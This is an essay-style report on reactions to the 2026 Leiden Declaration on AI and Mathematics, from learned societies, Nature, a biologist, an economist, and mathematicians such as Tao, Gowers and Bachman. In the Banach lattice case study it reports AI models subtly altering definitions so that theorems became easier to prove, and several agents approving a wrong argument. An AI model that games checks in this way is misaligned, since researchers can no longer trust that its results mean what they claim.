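Bug.hr's links to its own archive also let readers see that the site had earlier reported AI's successes with much less hesitation, a comparison that Futurism's readers did not have. One link leads to a report that ChatGPT 5.2 had solved three Erdős problems in a week, and another to a report that AI had independently solved Erdős's geometry question. In June, Vrbanus wrote that amateurs had "allegedly" solved such problems and that experts were still arguing about whether AI had changed the field.

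## Learned societies, Nature and calls for similar declarations in other sciences

The working group had asked professional organisations to endorse the Declaration and add provisions of their own. Several mathematical societies endorsed it, others only passed on the news, and the European Mathematical Society declined. Outside mathematics, the editors of *Nature*, a biologist and an economist wanted other disciplines to write similar declarations.

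### Endorsing, welcoming and passing on

In mid-June the IMU was still the only institution on the Declaration's list of endorsements. The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, at Carnegie Mellon University, endorsed it on 24 July, according to the Leiden Declaration's *News* (2026) page. This endorsement suggests that people who develop tools for computer-aided reasoning need not see the Declaration as an attack on them. The website's administrators also count the Mexican, Turkish and Norwegian mathematical societies as supporters, along with the Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics in Budapest.

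"Support" may be too strong a word in the last case. The Rényi Institute (2026) reported on 30 June that several of its senior researchers had signed, which does not commit the institute itself. The institute was plainly sympathetic and may have taken a formal decision later. Its article also lists the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics as having endorsed the text. This is probably a mistake arising from the personal statement of Peter Scholze, one of that institute's directors, since the Declaration's website does not list the institute as a supporter.

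Accounts also conflict on whether the Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematical research centre in Cambridge, endorsed the Declaration. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) reported on the day of release that it had. But the Declaration's website lists the Newton Institute only among the bodies that announced the text, and the site's administrators would have had good reason to list an endorsement. The Oxford notice also wrongly calls all 16 authors mathematicians, so the website is probably more reliable.

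The Edinburgh Mathematical Society did more than announce the Declaration. In a two-sentence notice, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, it "welcomes the timely and important" text but does not endorse it. Both this society and the European Mathematical Society call themselves "the EMS", so a reader of both notices could think that one society had welcomed the Declaration in June and turned it down in August.

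The London Mathematical Society only publicised the Declaration. In its notice of 2 June, the society summarises the Declaration and mentions that it identifies "several potential issues", but offers no opinion on them. The notice ends with a link to the society's own policy on AI and publications. A society with its own policy may hesitate to endorse another, because members could ask which to follow.

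The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications sounded much more alarmed only because it had reprinted the declaration's press release, and reprinting the release doesn't commit the institute to its contents.

### Why the European Mathematical Society declined

In a statement titled *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, the European Mathematical Society's Executive Committee announced on 5 August that it had "decided not to formally endorse the Declaration". The committee explained that mathematicians hold a wide range of views on the text and that its own discussions reflected them. It added that AI's role is changing rapidly and its long-term effects are still emerging. It also wanted more attention to the opportunities AI may create.

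The point about opportunities is partly fair. In the preamble, the working group acknowledges that some researchers are enthusiastic about new discoveries, but none of the 23 recommendations is about using AI to do better mathematics. The closest are the advice to keep up with the technology and the proposals for public laboratories and computing. However, the committee could have endorsed the text and added the missing part itself, since the working group had invited societies to add provisions. The IMU did something similar when it mentioned "new and exciting opportunities" in its endorsement.

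The uncertainty about AI's future is a weaker reason, because the working group doesn't try to predict how good AI will become at mathematics. Asking authors to name the tools they used makes sense whether progress speeds up or stalls.

The committee's best reason is probably that mathematicians disagree about the Declaration. A society has to represent members who work with AI companies as well as those who refuse to, and the Declaration covers political questions on which a society's members may not agree. The committee did not say which parts of the Declaration had caused the disagreement.

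The committee declined to endorse the Declaration but called it "a valuable contribution to an essential and timely discussion". The London Mathematical Society did not endorse it either, and its summary contained no praise as warm.

### The IMU's General Assembly and the American Mathematical Society

The IMU's General Assembly, in which delegates of the national communities vote, met in New York on 20 and 21 July, with 157 delegates from 66 countries. It neither confirmed nor challenged the union's June endorsement of the Declaration. None of the 15 resolutions in the International Mathematical Union's *Resolutions of the IMU General Assembly 2026* (2026) mentions AI or the Declaration. The assembly thanked organisers, approved budgets, amended the statutes, created a medal and called for fewer obstacles to international collaboration.

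The union's endorsement therefore comes from its leadership. Sorger had told the member organisations in June that the Executive Committee and the Committee on Publishing had "followed the development of the declaration closely", but did not mention a vote by the members. This makes the endorsement less representative than phrases such as "the world's mathematicians" suggest. However, the delegates showed no sign of regretting the endorsement. They elected Ulrike Tillmann, who had supplied the IMU's statement of support, as the next president and gave Sorger another term as secretary general, though they may have done so for unrelated reasons.

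AI was one of the strongest themes of the congress that followed in Philadelphia, according to the International Mathematical Union's *IMU News 138* (2026). The union included a presentation on the Declaration in a panel that also covered fraudulent publishing. Sorger and the president, Hiraku Nakajima, concluded that mathematicians must engage with the new tools, "neither dismissing their possibilities nor ignoring the questions they raise". In the same newsletter, the heads of the Committee for Women in Mathematics disclose at the end of their report that they used AI for language editing and proofreading.

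The American Mathematical Society publicized the Declaration widely. According to the Rényi Institute, the society had published the text in several venues by the end of June. In September its magazine, the *Notices*, carried an article on the Declaration by Siobhan Roberts, who had covered the release for *The New York Times*. Bryna Kra, the society's president from 2023 to 2025, was a member of the working group. None of this is an endorsement, and on 2 December the Declaration's website still did not list the society among its institutional supporters.

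### The Italian Mathematical Union's reflections

The Italian Mathematical Union (UMI) used the Declaration as a starting point for its own reflections of July 2026. The UMI notes the IMU's endorsement and the many individual signatures but does not announce an endorsement of its own. It shares the Declaration's main concerns, asking for transparency about AI's part in a result and quoting Scholze's view that the goal of research is human understanding. Its tone is more hopeful than the Declaration's, and it writes that AI "offers extraordinary opportunities" and could help mathematicians look for counterexamples, find proof strategies and formalize results.

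The UMI also says that mathematicians can help explain how machine-learning models work and make them more reliable, a point almost absent from the Declaration. The working group writes mostly about companies taking published proofs as training material. The UMI expects AI to change some areas of mathematics fairly soon and others much less. If so, a single standard for the whole discipline could fit badly, for example when hiring committees compare people from fast-changing areas with people from areas that AI has hardly touched.

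The most original part of the UMI's text concerns how institutions judge people. The Declaration warns that AI may distort hiring, funding and recognition, but its recommendations say little about what a hiring committee should do. The UMI notes that no shared criteria exist. It compares AI with a co-author or a supervisor, since committees already have to work out how much of a joint paper or doctoral thesis is the candidate's own. Disclosure doesn't settle this, because a candidate may truthfully report that a model helped with a proof without making clear whether the candidate had the main idea.

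The UMI suggests that, where appropriate, hiring committees interview candidates to find out whether they understand their results and how independently they work. Interviews would identify candidates who can't explain their own theorems, but would show less reliably who came up with them, because a capable mathematician can later come to understand a machine's proof thoroughly. They also take time and favour people who speak well under pressure. Even so, the proposal is more concrete than anything the Declaration says about hiring.

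The UMI worries that students who turn to AI too early may never fully learn to form conjectures, spot errors or build an argument. It does not want to limit the use of AI and proposes to work out shared guidelines through an open discussion among Italian mathematicians.

### *Nature*'s endorsement

On 18 June, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Mathematicians are developing rules for AI use — other fields should follow". Leiden University's *Leiden is gaining a reputation for hosting meetings on integrity in science* (2026) reproduces its central passages. The editors write that the Declaration recognises the power of a transformative technology while urging researchers to protect human judgement, transparency and fairness. They were impressed that its supporters included both optimists and people "deeply sceptical of AI". The journal "wholeheartedly endorses both the declaration process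 and its conclusions" and, because the principles are "foundational to science", wants the discussion to "stretch to other fields".

The emphasis on process is sensible, because another discipline can copy the way the working group brought people with opposing views together and kept talking for eight months, even if it can't simply copy the recommendations. Kra told the Rényi Institute that the group had first imagined a document of no more than two pages. It grew to 11 as members argued over what to include and why. However, a text that both sceptics and optimists can sign has to leave out much of what they disagree about.

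Endorsing the conclusions is a bigger step for a journal, because one of them is that publishing agreements should let authors opt out of having their work used to train AI. *Nature*'s editors can support that in an editorial, but its publisher writes the agreements.

On 27 July *Nature* published another piece, "How to prevent AI from harming mathematics", in World View, its column for personal opinion. Its sole author was Jim Portegies, who had convened the working group and had presented the Declaration at the Philadelphia congress the day before. The piece gives the view of one of the Declaration's authors, whereas the June editorial gave the journal's own. Portegies knows AI from his own work, having moved to it from mathematics for data analysis, according to the Lorentz Center's *Interview with Jim Portegies*.

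*Nature*'s editors returned to one of the Declaration's themes on 16 September with an editorial headed "AI companies must work with the research community to protect attribution".

### A declaration for biology

C. Brandon Ogbunu, a computational biologist at Yale, hoped that the Declaration would "spawn proper copycats". In *Biologists Should Articulate Their Position on AI*, an opinion piece published in the science magazine Undark on 2 July, Ogbunu proposed applying several of its recommendations to biology almost unchanged. Ogbunu argued that researchers should disclose their tools and take responsibility for their findings, that credit should go to people, and that early-career scientists should be protected from incentives that reward publishing many papers over real insight.

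Ogbunu thinks biology needs more than this because its truths are "noisy and context-dependent". One example is epistasis, in which the effect of a gene variant depends on other genes. A mutation that makes one strain of a virus resistant to a drug may do nothing in another strain, or even harm it. Other findings hold in a dish but not in a body, or in mice but not in primates. Ogbunu writes that mathematicians fear a counterfeit proof, but biologists often can't say what an authentic finding would look like.

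Ogbunu's contrast between mathematics and biology is useful, though he misdescribes how mathematicians check proofs. He writes that one can identify a counterfeit by comparing it with the genuine proof. For a new theorem no genuine proof exists yet, so a referee has to go through the steps of the argument. Mathematicians, unlike biologists, have a way to settle whether each step follows from the ones before.

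Ogbunu's first additional rule is that biologists should validate AI-generated hypotheses in the wet lab, with experiments on actual cells, molecules or organisms. This is the nearest biological counterpart to checking a proof, but it is less conclusive. If a model predicts that a mutation causes drug resistance and an experiment on one strain confirms it, the prediction may still fail in another strain. By Ogbunu's own reasoning, a good rule would require authors to state the conditions under which they tested a prediction, and perhaps to test it under several.

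The second addition concerns training data from the "biological commons". Ogbunu does not say what the rules should be. The Declaration's clause on consent would not be enough because it protects authors, and a human genome in a public database also has a donor, whose interests may differ from those of the scientists who sequenced it.

Ogbunu also wants closer scrutiny of any model whose output will eventually affect a patient or an ecosystem. The Declaration asks mathematicians to weigh the ethical consequences of their own research and leaves the judgement to them. Those consequences are hard to weigh for a theorem because its uses may be decades away. The possible harm from a model that recommends treatments would come much sooner and is easier to foresee, so it is more reasonable to have someone else check the model.

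Finally, Ogbunu would give a biology declaration version numbers and a published timetable for revision, because a policy written for this summer's models "might already be miscalibrated by winter". He thinks a mathematical declaration can aspire to permanence because proofs stay valid for centuries. But rules about AI tools age just as quickly in mathematics, so a revision timetable would have suited the mathematicians too. The working group dated its text to the technology of May 2026, as Ogbunu acknowledges, and Kra did not expect to revise it for at least a year. By late November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed the Riemann hypothesis and two Navier–Stokes problems among those resolved with substantial help from AI.

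### "Own the output" in economics

Abdel-Hameed Nawar, an economist at Cairo University, wants economic associations in the Arab world and beyond to adopt similar standards. He sums them up in the Arab News article *Economics needs rules for responsible AI* as "Use AI, but own the output". Economists would disclose their tools and take sole responsibility for their analysis, causal claims and policy recommendations.

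Regression is the standard statistical method for relating one quantity to others, and Nawar has seen how easily automated tools produce regressions that look authoritative but mislead. These may present correlation as causation, overstate statistical significance, or give complicated results without explaining the economic mechanism. The last complaint is close to the mathematicians' insistence that a proof should show why something is true.

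The slogan summarizes the Declaration's advice on responsibility well, but both halves leave something out. "Use AI" is an instruction, whereas the working group asks mathematicians to consider whether to use a tool at all. "Own the output" puts the whole burden on the researcher and doesn't address the companies' conduct or the economists who can't afford the best models, although Nawar does complain that companies train AI on copyrighted economic literature "without compensation or attribution". Nawar added the point about compensation, as the working group asks for consent and credit but never mentions payment.

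Nawar would go further than the Declaration and tie research funding and publication in peer-reviewed journals to following the principles. The working group asks funders only to take its values into account, and only for projects in which academics collaborate with industry. Nawar's version would have more force, but someone would have to check compliance, and economists who used AI without disclosing it would be hard to catch.

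Accepting responsibility also doesn't make errors easier to find. An economist can sincerely vouch for a regression and still be wrong about what caused what. To find such errors, readers would also need the data and code, which economists would share if they followed the Declaration's advice on open science.

### What depends on proof

The recommendations on disclosure, authorship, attribution and responsibility would work in almost any discipline because they concern honesty between colleagues. The advice that governments consult experts and pay for public computing would too. Kra was convinced that many of the group's observations apply to other sciences and to society as a whole, and she knew of lawyers already working on something similar. *Researchers Unite to Promote Responsible Use of AI* (2026), published by HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network that includes the Rényi Institute,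 also presents the Declaration as a model for other disciplines.

The recommendations on checking are harder to apply to other sciences. The working group asks authors to supply formal proofs where feasible, and suggests that organisations insist on formal verification when appropriate. Neither biology nor economics has an equivalent of formal proof for its empirical claims. The Declaration also rests on the principle that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument. A biologist needs a laboratory to repeat an experiment, and an economist may need confidential tax or company records.

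The gap between mathematics and economics is narrower than it looks, since even with a proof in Lean, somebody has to check that the code expresses what mathematicians meant. Similarly, rerunning an economist's code can confirm the numbers without showing whether they support the causal claim. In both fields, the machine handles the routine part and an expert has to judge the rest, which is much larger in economics.

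A declaration for another science would also need a different explanation of why companies are interested in the field. Experiments on living cells are slow and expensive, and can't give AI developers the instant feedback they get from formal proofs, so a biology declaration might focus more on who controls the data and the laboratories.

### Has anyone changed a rule?

On 2 December the Declaration's website listed endorsements, articles and events, but no journal, funder or society that had changed a rule because of it. The site's administrators would surely have wanted to announce such a change, though a journal could have amended its instructions to authors without telling them. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* itself notes that many journals and publishers already had guidelines on disclosing AI use, so its influence would be hard to isolate.

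Those guidelines differ. Kra told the Rényi Institute that publishers disagree about which uses of AI authors should disclose, and how, and that mathematicians need to tell publishers what they want. Common rules would probably help authors more than another separate policy. Several societies would have to act together to get them, which is harder when one of the largest groupings in Europe has declined to endorse the declaration.

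Plans for national guidelines come closest to new rules. Besides the UMI's initiative, the Hungarian Academy of Sciences' mathematics section, the Rényi Institute and the János Bolyai Mathematical Society planned a joint autumn event to discuss guidelines for Hungarian organisations and researchers. The network AI & Mathematics in the Netherlands (AIM) drafted a national vision for a workshop in Amsterdam on 4 December. AIM's *AI4Math Workshop* (2026) lists the Declaration first among the discussions it meant to build on, ahead of the Fields medallists' statement. In the draft, Brune and van Erven want humans to remain responsible for understanding a result, judging its value and vouching for its correctness. They also say more than the Declaration does about what mathematicians could do with AI, including building shared formal libraries and collaborating on a much larger scale.

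## What mathematicians wrote in support and in criticism

Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) is perhaps the fullest case for the Declaration from outside the working group. The essay grew out of his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao asks readers to suppose, whether or not they believe or welcome it, that AI tools will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics at a reasonable cost. He then asks what mathematicians are trying to achieve.

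Mathematicians could leave their goals vague for a long time because those goals tended to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique on the way, and others then taught it and found uses for it. Solving problems was a fair measure of progress toward the other goals. Tao expects AI to make this measure unreliable, as Goodhart's law predicts: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Generative AI is unusually good at producing work that only looks successful, and AI companies have financial reasons to pursue results they can advertise.

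### Five stages of solving a problem

Tao starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and revises it each time it falls short. Many proposed solutions are wrong, so he adds that they must be verified. But a computer may verify a proof that no human can explain, so he adds that someone must also write it up clearly. The Erdős problems website already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to vouch for the proofs they submitted.

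AI may also make mathematical writing too smooth by removing the traces that authors usually leave when they struggled with a step, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Readers use these traces to see where to slow down. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, covered in Tao's own frustrated notes. He says that struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

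Once a result has been clearly written up, other mathematicians still have to absorb it and use it in their own work. Over many years they rework it for textbooks, replacing the first proof with a better one and connecting it to related results. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable. AI tools also depend on this stage, because they learn from theories that people have already reworked.

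If AI mainly speeds up proof production, a backlog will form at every later stage. Tao calls this a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", which journals, prizes and hiring rules were not designed to handle.

Tao values the Declaration because it helps with those later stages. He quotes four of its recommendations to individuals, on disclosing tools, helping reviewers, keeping authorship human and giving proper attribution, and calls the text "an excellent starting point". He goes further than the Declaration in two ways. He wants mathematicians to attach less prestige to being first with a proof and more to explaining and refereeing proofs. He also proposes that authors publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. The working group suggests only that organisations might require a human description of the central argument.

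Tao's test would keep a computer-checked proof out of journals if nobody could explain it. This is awkward, because mathematicians would still know that the theorem is true and may want to build on it.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude, and written in some 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's community certified it the next day. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) asks what mathematicians had acquired at that moment, and distinguishes knowledge, meaning results and the evidence for them, from an intellectual grasp of how the ideas fit together. Certification supplied the knowledge. The length of the code does not rule out an intellectual grasp of the proof, because formal code spells out every routine step and the main ideas may be much shorter.

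### How much to disclose

Tao thinks mathematicians must avoid "at all costs" a situation in which authors use AI secretly for fear of criticism. In a thread about the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on the technology forum Hacker News, one anonymous commenter recommended hiding AI use, arguing that disclosure gives critics a reason to dismiss the work. Authors do have that incentive, and one remedy is for well-known people to make disclosure normal. Tao's essay ends with a note that AI helped with the literature search, the diagrams, the text and the conversion from slides.

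A disclosure of AI use can be honest and still tell readers little. Hadari and Koberda write that one of them was asked in September for an opinion on a paper and began to suspect that AI had written all of it. The paper disclosed AI help, but too vaguely for a reader to tell whether that was true. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), which cites the Declaration, has a one-sentence "AI Declaration" that all text and arguments are the authors' own. That is clearer, but it leaves open whether they used AI to search the literature, which Tao thought worth mentioning.

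In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), Axel Boldt of Metropolitan State University in Minnesota welcomes the Declaration's advice on disclosure, prior work and formal proofs, but wants much more detail. The working group asks for formal proofs only "where feasible and appropriate" and doesn't mention prompts. Boldt would require formalization when a result comes from a language model. Authors would also have to explain the result themselves and publish the exact prompts, the model version and any harness (software that guides a model by feeding it further prompts, data or tools).

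Boldt's best example is the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem in graph theory that an OpenAI model settled in July. OpenAI published the whole two-page prompt, so other mathematicians can now copy its technique of having several agents pursue different approaches in parallel while others look for mistakes in their work. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, in algebraic geometry, appeared on social media the same month without any explanation. Boldt fears that prompting methods could become secret, and recalls the sixteenth-century mathematicians who hid their solution to the cubic equation.

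One objection is that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so nobody can exactly repeat the work. Boldt replies that chemists also describe experiments in which chance plays a part, and that others can run the prompt several times and compare the results. This works only if they can use the model. Outsiders could still learn something about technique from the prompt for an internal model, but they couldn't test it.

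Boldt also considers the complaint that these rules are unfair because other mathematicians don't have to follow them. He answers that people who publish AI results have done "substantially less work" and should carry a heavier burden of proof. This is a poor justification, because some of them have worked just as hard. The working group gives a better justification when it asks organisations for standards that fit the risks of each technique. Mistakes in AI-written proofs are common and hard to spot, however long the author spent on the paper.

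### A case study by heavy users of AI

Some of the best evidence on these norms comes from mathematicians who use AI heavily. In *Banach Lattices and Phase Retrieval* (2026), de Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues describe several months of work with Claude, GPT and Lean, and cite the Declaration with approval.

Phase retrieval means reconstructing a signal when instruments record only its size at each point and lose its phase, as happens in crystallography. If $T$ describes the measurement, one knows $|Tx|$ and wants $x$. Multiplying $x$ by a number $\lambda$ of absolute value 1 changes nothing that one can measure, so the best one can hope for is to find $x$ up to such a factor. Small errors in measurement should also cause only small errors in the answer, which means finding a constant $C$ such that

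$$\inf_{|\lambda|=1}\|x-\lambda y\| \le C\,\big\||Tx|-|Ty|\big\|.$$

The group had long been working on one version of this problem. In March, GPT 5.4 proposed a strategy for the main missing step and carried it out mostly incorrectly, but the mathematicians saw that the strategy was sound. With their earlier notes and more help from the model, they produced a Lean-checked proof within 72 hours. Generalizing it took another six weeks, about as long as they think writing it by hand would have taken.

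Failures far outnumbered successes. In one case, five separate AI agents approved essentially the same argument, which was completely wrong. In another, a model's reasoning was correct but relied on a publication that turned out to have a gap. The models also tended to change definitions slightly in ways that made theorems much easier to prove, so people had to check each definition and every definition it relied on.

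The group once obtained a Lean certificate for a technical construction within 48 hours but did not feel that it had a proof. Its members went back to understand the argument, generalize it and trace the sources the model had left out. The group's students first finished their projects that did not involve AI, so that they would get full credit for them. For papers written with AI, students had to say which contributions were their own and explain the arguments aloud, a requirement close to Tao's test of whether an author can give a talk.

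De Dios Pont and colleagues say they benefited from "following these protocols", meaning the Declaration's. But they made their breakthrough in March, and the Declaration came out in June, so at first they must have been following norms they already held. Their experience supports those norms but doesn't show that the Declaration changed anyone's behaviour. It also offers little evidence about independence from industry, since they relied on commercial models. They treat the models' training on mathematics as proof of how useful mathematicians' work is, while the working group complains that companies used that work without consent.

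### Bachman on culture and values

David Bachman, a professor of mathematics, data science and computer science, published a more critical assessment, titled *The Leiden Declaration*, in June. He thinks the working group states the values of mathematics well but that its recommendations mostly protect the culture of mathematics, by which he seems to mean its customs of citation, publication and tenure. He writes that trying to keep a culture unchanged through a technological upheaval is usually "a losing battle". He would rather see mathematicians develop new forms of recognition and new ways to evaluate results that may be correct and important but not fully comprehensible.

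A Hacker News commenter put this criticism more crudely, as "gate keeping and resistance to change". Against this criticism, someone replying to a reader in the comments at Silicon Reckoner pointed out that many of the Declaration's authors are "quite keen on AI".

Bachman's distinction works well for customs such as counting publications, which mathematicians could abandon without losing anything they care about. It is harder to apply to understanding, because only people can keep understanding alive. Timothy Gowers, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, asks readers to imagine a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The literature would survive, but reviving the subject would take decades. Gowers fears that AI could cause the same loss of expertise more gently, by leaving people with no reason to spend years becoming experts. If he is right, part of the culture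 is worth defending because the values depend on it.

Gowers, a Fields medallist, attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign. He is glad the Declaration exists and agrees with most of it, but thinks it is too confident in places. He agrees with Bachman that some customs will have to change. If one person gets a model to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another works out what the solution means and explains it to everyone else, Gowers thinks the second person should get most of the credit.

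### The price of lost credit

Bachman calls on AI developers to fix missing citations but doubts that this would be enough. Mathematicians normally cite only the results a proof uses directly, not the earlier results behind them. Bachman expects that as AI-generated proofs multiply, they will increasingly cite one another, and the human work they build on will go uncited. Bachman sees nothing in the recommendations to prevent this.

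He then questions whether it would be so bad. Mathematical truths belong to humanity, he argues, and if AI trained on human work can extend them faster, lost credit "may just be the price to pay". The argument is serious because most mathematicians want to know whether theorems are true.

But citations also help readers check proofs. De Dios Pont and colleagues found that models sometimes used published results while leaving out essential conditions, which can invalidate a whole proof. Such omissions are harder to notice without the source. Losing credit would also hurt younger mathematicians more than established ones. As Bachman himself explains, a theorem brings its author little directly, and grants, promotion and tenure depend on the credit for it. Established mathematicians already have these things. His new forms of recognition might compensate younger ones, but he doesn't say what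 they would be.

### Who is the author?

Gowers doubts the instruction to "affirm the humanity of authorship" more than the rest of the advice to individuals. He was one of the nine mathematicians who explained OpenAI's unit distance proof, and he does not think any human should get credit for the solution itself. He can imagine a future in which theorems have no owners, much as most stars have no names, and suspects people would get used to it.

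Some supporters also doubt that authorship can be reserved for humans. In a comment on the Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page, Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney praises the advice on ethics and on frameworks for collaboration, but calls human-only authorship "already (!) unrealistic". Isabel Dahlgren, in *The Leiden Declaration*, an essay with the same title as Bachman's, admiringly compares the text to a love letter. But she also raises the case of Erdős problem 1196. GPT-5.4 Pro found a proof after a prompt from Liam Price, and experts then checked it. Dahlgren asks who wrote the proof, and naming only the experts seems misleading to her.

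The working group's best defence is that it speaks of "collective human labor", so a machine can go without credit even if no single person has earned it. But the group asks humans to keep both credit and responsibility, and a person can take responsibility for a proof without having earned credit for it. Hans-Christoph Grunau of Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg, commenting on the Leiden Declaration, cares most that human authors take full responsibility for developing and checking a proof. People can at least check a proof they did not discover. The recommendation would be easier to follow if the working group had asked for a responsible human in every case and let credit depend on what each person did.

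### Training data and peer review

Gowers also questions the clause on consent for training data. Mathematicians now post almost everything on arXiv before a journal publishes it, and he thinks they can hardly ask companies not to use what is already on the internet. He adds that mathematicians are usually delighted when others learn from their work, and asks what right a machine violates by doing the same.

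In another comment on the Leiden Declaration, Sagar Malhotra of the Technical University of Vienna asks whether mathematicians will let large companies appropriate "the collective labour of publicly funded research". This concern may explain why someone would welcome human readers but object to the training of a commercial model. A student who learns from a paper does not normally become a product that a company sells back to the university, although this difference does not establish a legal right.

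Gowers openly disagrees with the working group on peer review. He has long disliked the journal system and would welcome its collapse under a flood of AI papers if mathematicians found a better way to organise their knowledge. Delio Mugnolo of the University of Hagen, who did sign the Leiden Declaration, takes a milder view, writing in a comment on it that results do not need peer review as long as someone could review them at any time. A reader of Silicon Reckoner went further, calling the Declaration "basically obsolete" because a blog post should be enough if a formal proof comes with it.

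Grunau expects the opposite, that journals will matter more than ever because only they can almost guarantee correctness. That seems too generous, given how many errors referees miss. But the altered definitions in the Banach lattice study show that the Silicon Reckoner reader trusts formal proofs too much. Gowers has reason to worry less than the working group about unreliable arguments, since he had just formalized a complicated paper with Harmonic's Aristotle system without knowing any Lean. The same caution about definitions applies to his formalization.

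### Developers who resist military uses

Bachman finds it odd that the working group lists AI's dangers to society without mentioning its broader benefits. He is right that the group omits them. It says that mathematics has led to technology that "greatly improves everyday life", but credits AI only with benefits to research.

Bachman writes that at least some developers are "actively resisting" the uses that the Declaration condemns. His example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department over the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

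The working group does allow for such companies, writing that "some" general-purpose models have gravely troubling applications and that some developers will meet the Declaration's standards while others will not. But it does not mention that a leading developer had opposed these particular uses. The working group could also use this example to argue for regulation, because a company that refuses a customer on principle can later change its mind, and its competitors may accept the work.

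### Is it worth a delay?

Bachman differs most clearly from the Declaration's supporters over the final clause of its advice on choosing tools. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* first asks authors whether a non-proprietary, energy-efficient or small-scale system would be enough. If not, it says they should consider whether preserving the Declaration's values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results".

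Bachman reads this as putting human-centred norms ahead of the growth of knowledge. This reading is fair where the two conflict, although the working group asks individuals to weigh the choice and does not call for mathematics as a whole to slow down. His harder question is what happens when the alternative to using AI is having no proof. He imagines that the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis might run to 10 billion lines, too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Waiting would not help in that case, and the working group does not say whether mathematicians should accept such a proof.

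Tao thinks mathematics may lose nothing if an author takes an extra year and understands the result better, since proofs will soon be plentiful but understanding will still be scarce. Robert McConkey of Colorado State University Pueblo put the case for waiting more bluntly when he signed: "No research is worth it if we lose everything that makes us human." Hadari and Koberda, writing after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, think each generation has a duty to pass on the ability to take part in mathematics, even if humans are no better than machines at anything and progress no longer requires people.

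Gowers finds it hard to argue that everyone should do mathematics the slow way just because a tiny fraction of humanity enjoys it, but he would have preferred AI to develop more slowly. He says that watching GPT 5.6 Pro solve two problems he was fond of felt like having the rug pulled out from under his feet.

The length of the delay varies a great deal. In the Banach lattice study, working by hand would have added almost no time to the six-week generalization, but the group might have waited years for the idea that came in March. Delays in a field such as phase retrieval could also matter outside mathematics, because it has applications in imaging.

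A more practical weakness of the clause is that waiting does not necessarily delay the theorem, because a competitor with a faster commercial model can prove it first. The author who waited then loses the credit and perhaps a job. The Declaration warns of this disadvantage elsewhere. Individuals would give up much less by following its advice if hiring committees and journals stopped rewarding speed, as Tao wants.

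### "We need more"

Several signatories thought the Declaration did not go far enough. Alexander S. Moore of Westfield State University commented that the situation is "much worse" than the wording conveys. Malhotra supported the text "wholeheartedly" but wanted publicly owned AI, because he expects researchers to become subservient to AI companies without it. The working group recommends public laboratories and computing, but a university with its own computers might still have to rent the best models.

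Others wanted a different kind of text. Nolwenn Le Quellec, a doctoral student at Université Gustave Eiffel, rejects AI altogether in a comment on the Leiden Declaration, citing its effect on the climate and the treatment of poorly paid workers who label training data. The Declaration mentions environmental damage but not those workers. Constantin Meili, a doctoral student in Genoa, commented that too little is being done to protect the "spiritual and artistic beauty" of mathematics. It is hard to see what recommendation could satisfy Meili, and the Declaration could hardly have satisfied Le Quellec without losing the support of mathematicians who use AI.

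Nobody can enforce the Declaration, which is an obvious weakness, especially where companies are concerned, but neither Bachman nor Gowers raises it. Boldt comes close when he asks for requirements where the working group offers encouragement, though he doesn't say who would impose them. Troy Kaighin Astarte of Swansea University mentions having written a union branch motion on "Resisting AI". A union can at least bargain with an employer, but the working group does not suggest working through unions.

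Karthik Ganapathy, a postdoctoral fellow who co-wrote the Declaration, explains in UC San Diego's *A Call for the Ethical Use of AI in Mathematics* that its modest demands are "minimal baselines for scientific integrity" on which mathematicians broadly agree. This is a good reply to those who wanted a stronger text, since a ban on AI or on work with industry would have won far fewer signatures. But Ganapathy also hopes that the baselines will "insulate the discipline from market forces", which is a lot to expect of voluntary rules. He attributes much of the companies' influence to the attractive offers they make while academic jobs are insecure, a situation that better citations will not change.

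Gowers doubts that the companies have so much power. He argues that if one of them produced a lot of research that mathematicians found dull, it could not use its money to change their minds. In his experience, companies respond to criticism by trying to do whatever mathematicians say their systems cannot do. He may be right about what mathematicians admire, but money may still influence what they work on, especially if they are postdoctoral researchers who need a job next year.

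Michael Harris defended the Declaration in his Columbia column nine days after its release, before Gowers wrote about it. He says that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding, and that the field flourishes independently of the commercial AI market. He calls the Declaration a success "by any measure", citing the signatures and the IMU's endorsement, though these show agreement rather than compliance. Harris seems aware of the difference, because he adds that the work of ensuring respect for its principles is only beginning, but he does not say who will do it.

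## Signatures, the website and the events of autumn 2026

Nobody can enforce the Declaration, so its supporters have often cited its number of signatories. That number rose quickly in June and kept rising, but the debate about the Declaration changed much more. In September mathematicians published two further statements, both more alarmed in tone, and in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

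### Who signed, and how many

The Next Web counted 37 verified signatories on 2 June, and AFP reported more than 150 the same day. Karthik Ganapathy, a member of the working group, put the number at about 1,500 in *Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics*, a message to a Bielefeld University mailing list. Ganapathy probably wrote it in the first week, since VU Amsterdam reported more than 2,000 signatories by the end of that week. Michael Harris counted over 2,100 by 11 June, and the online edition of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* showed 2,616 names around 19 June.

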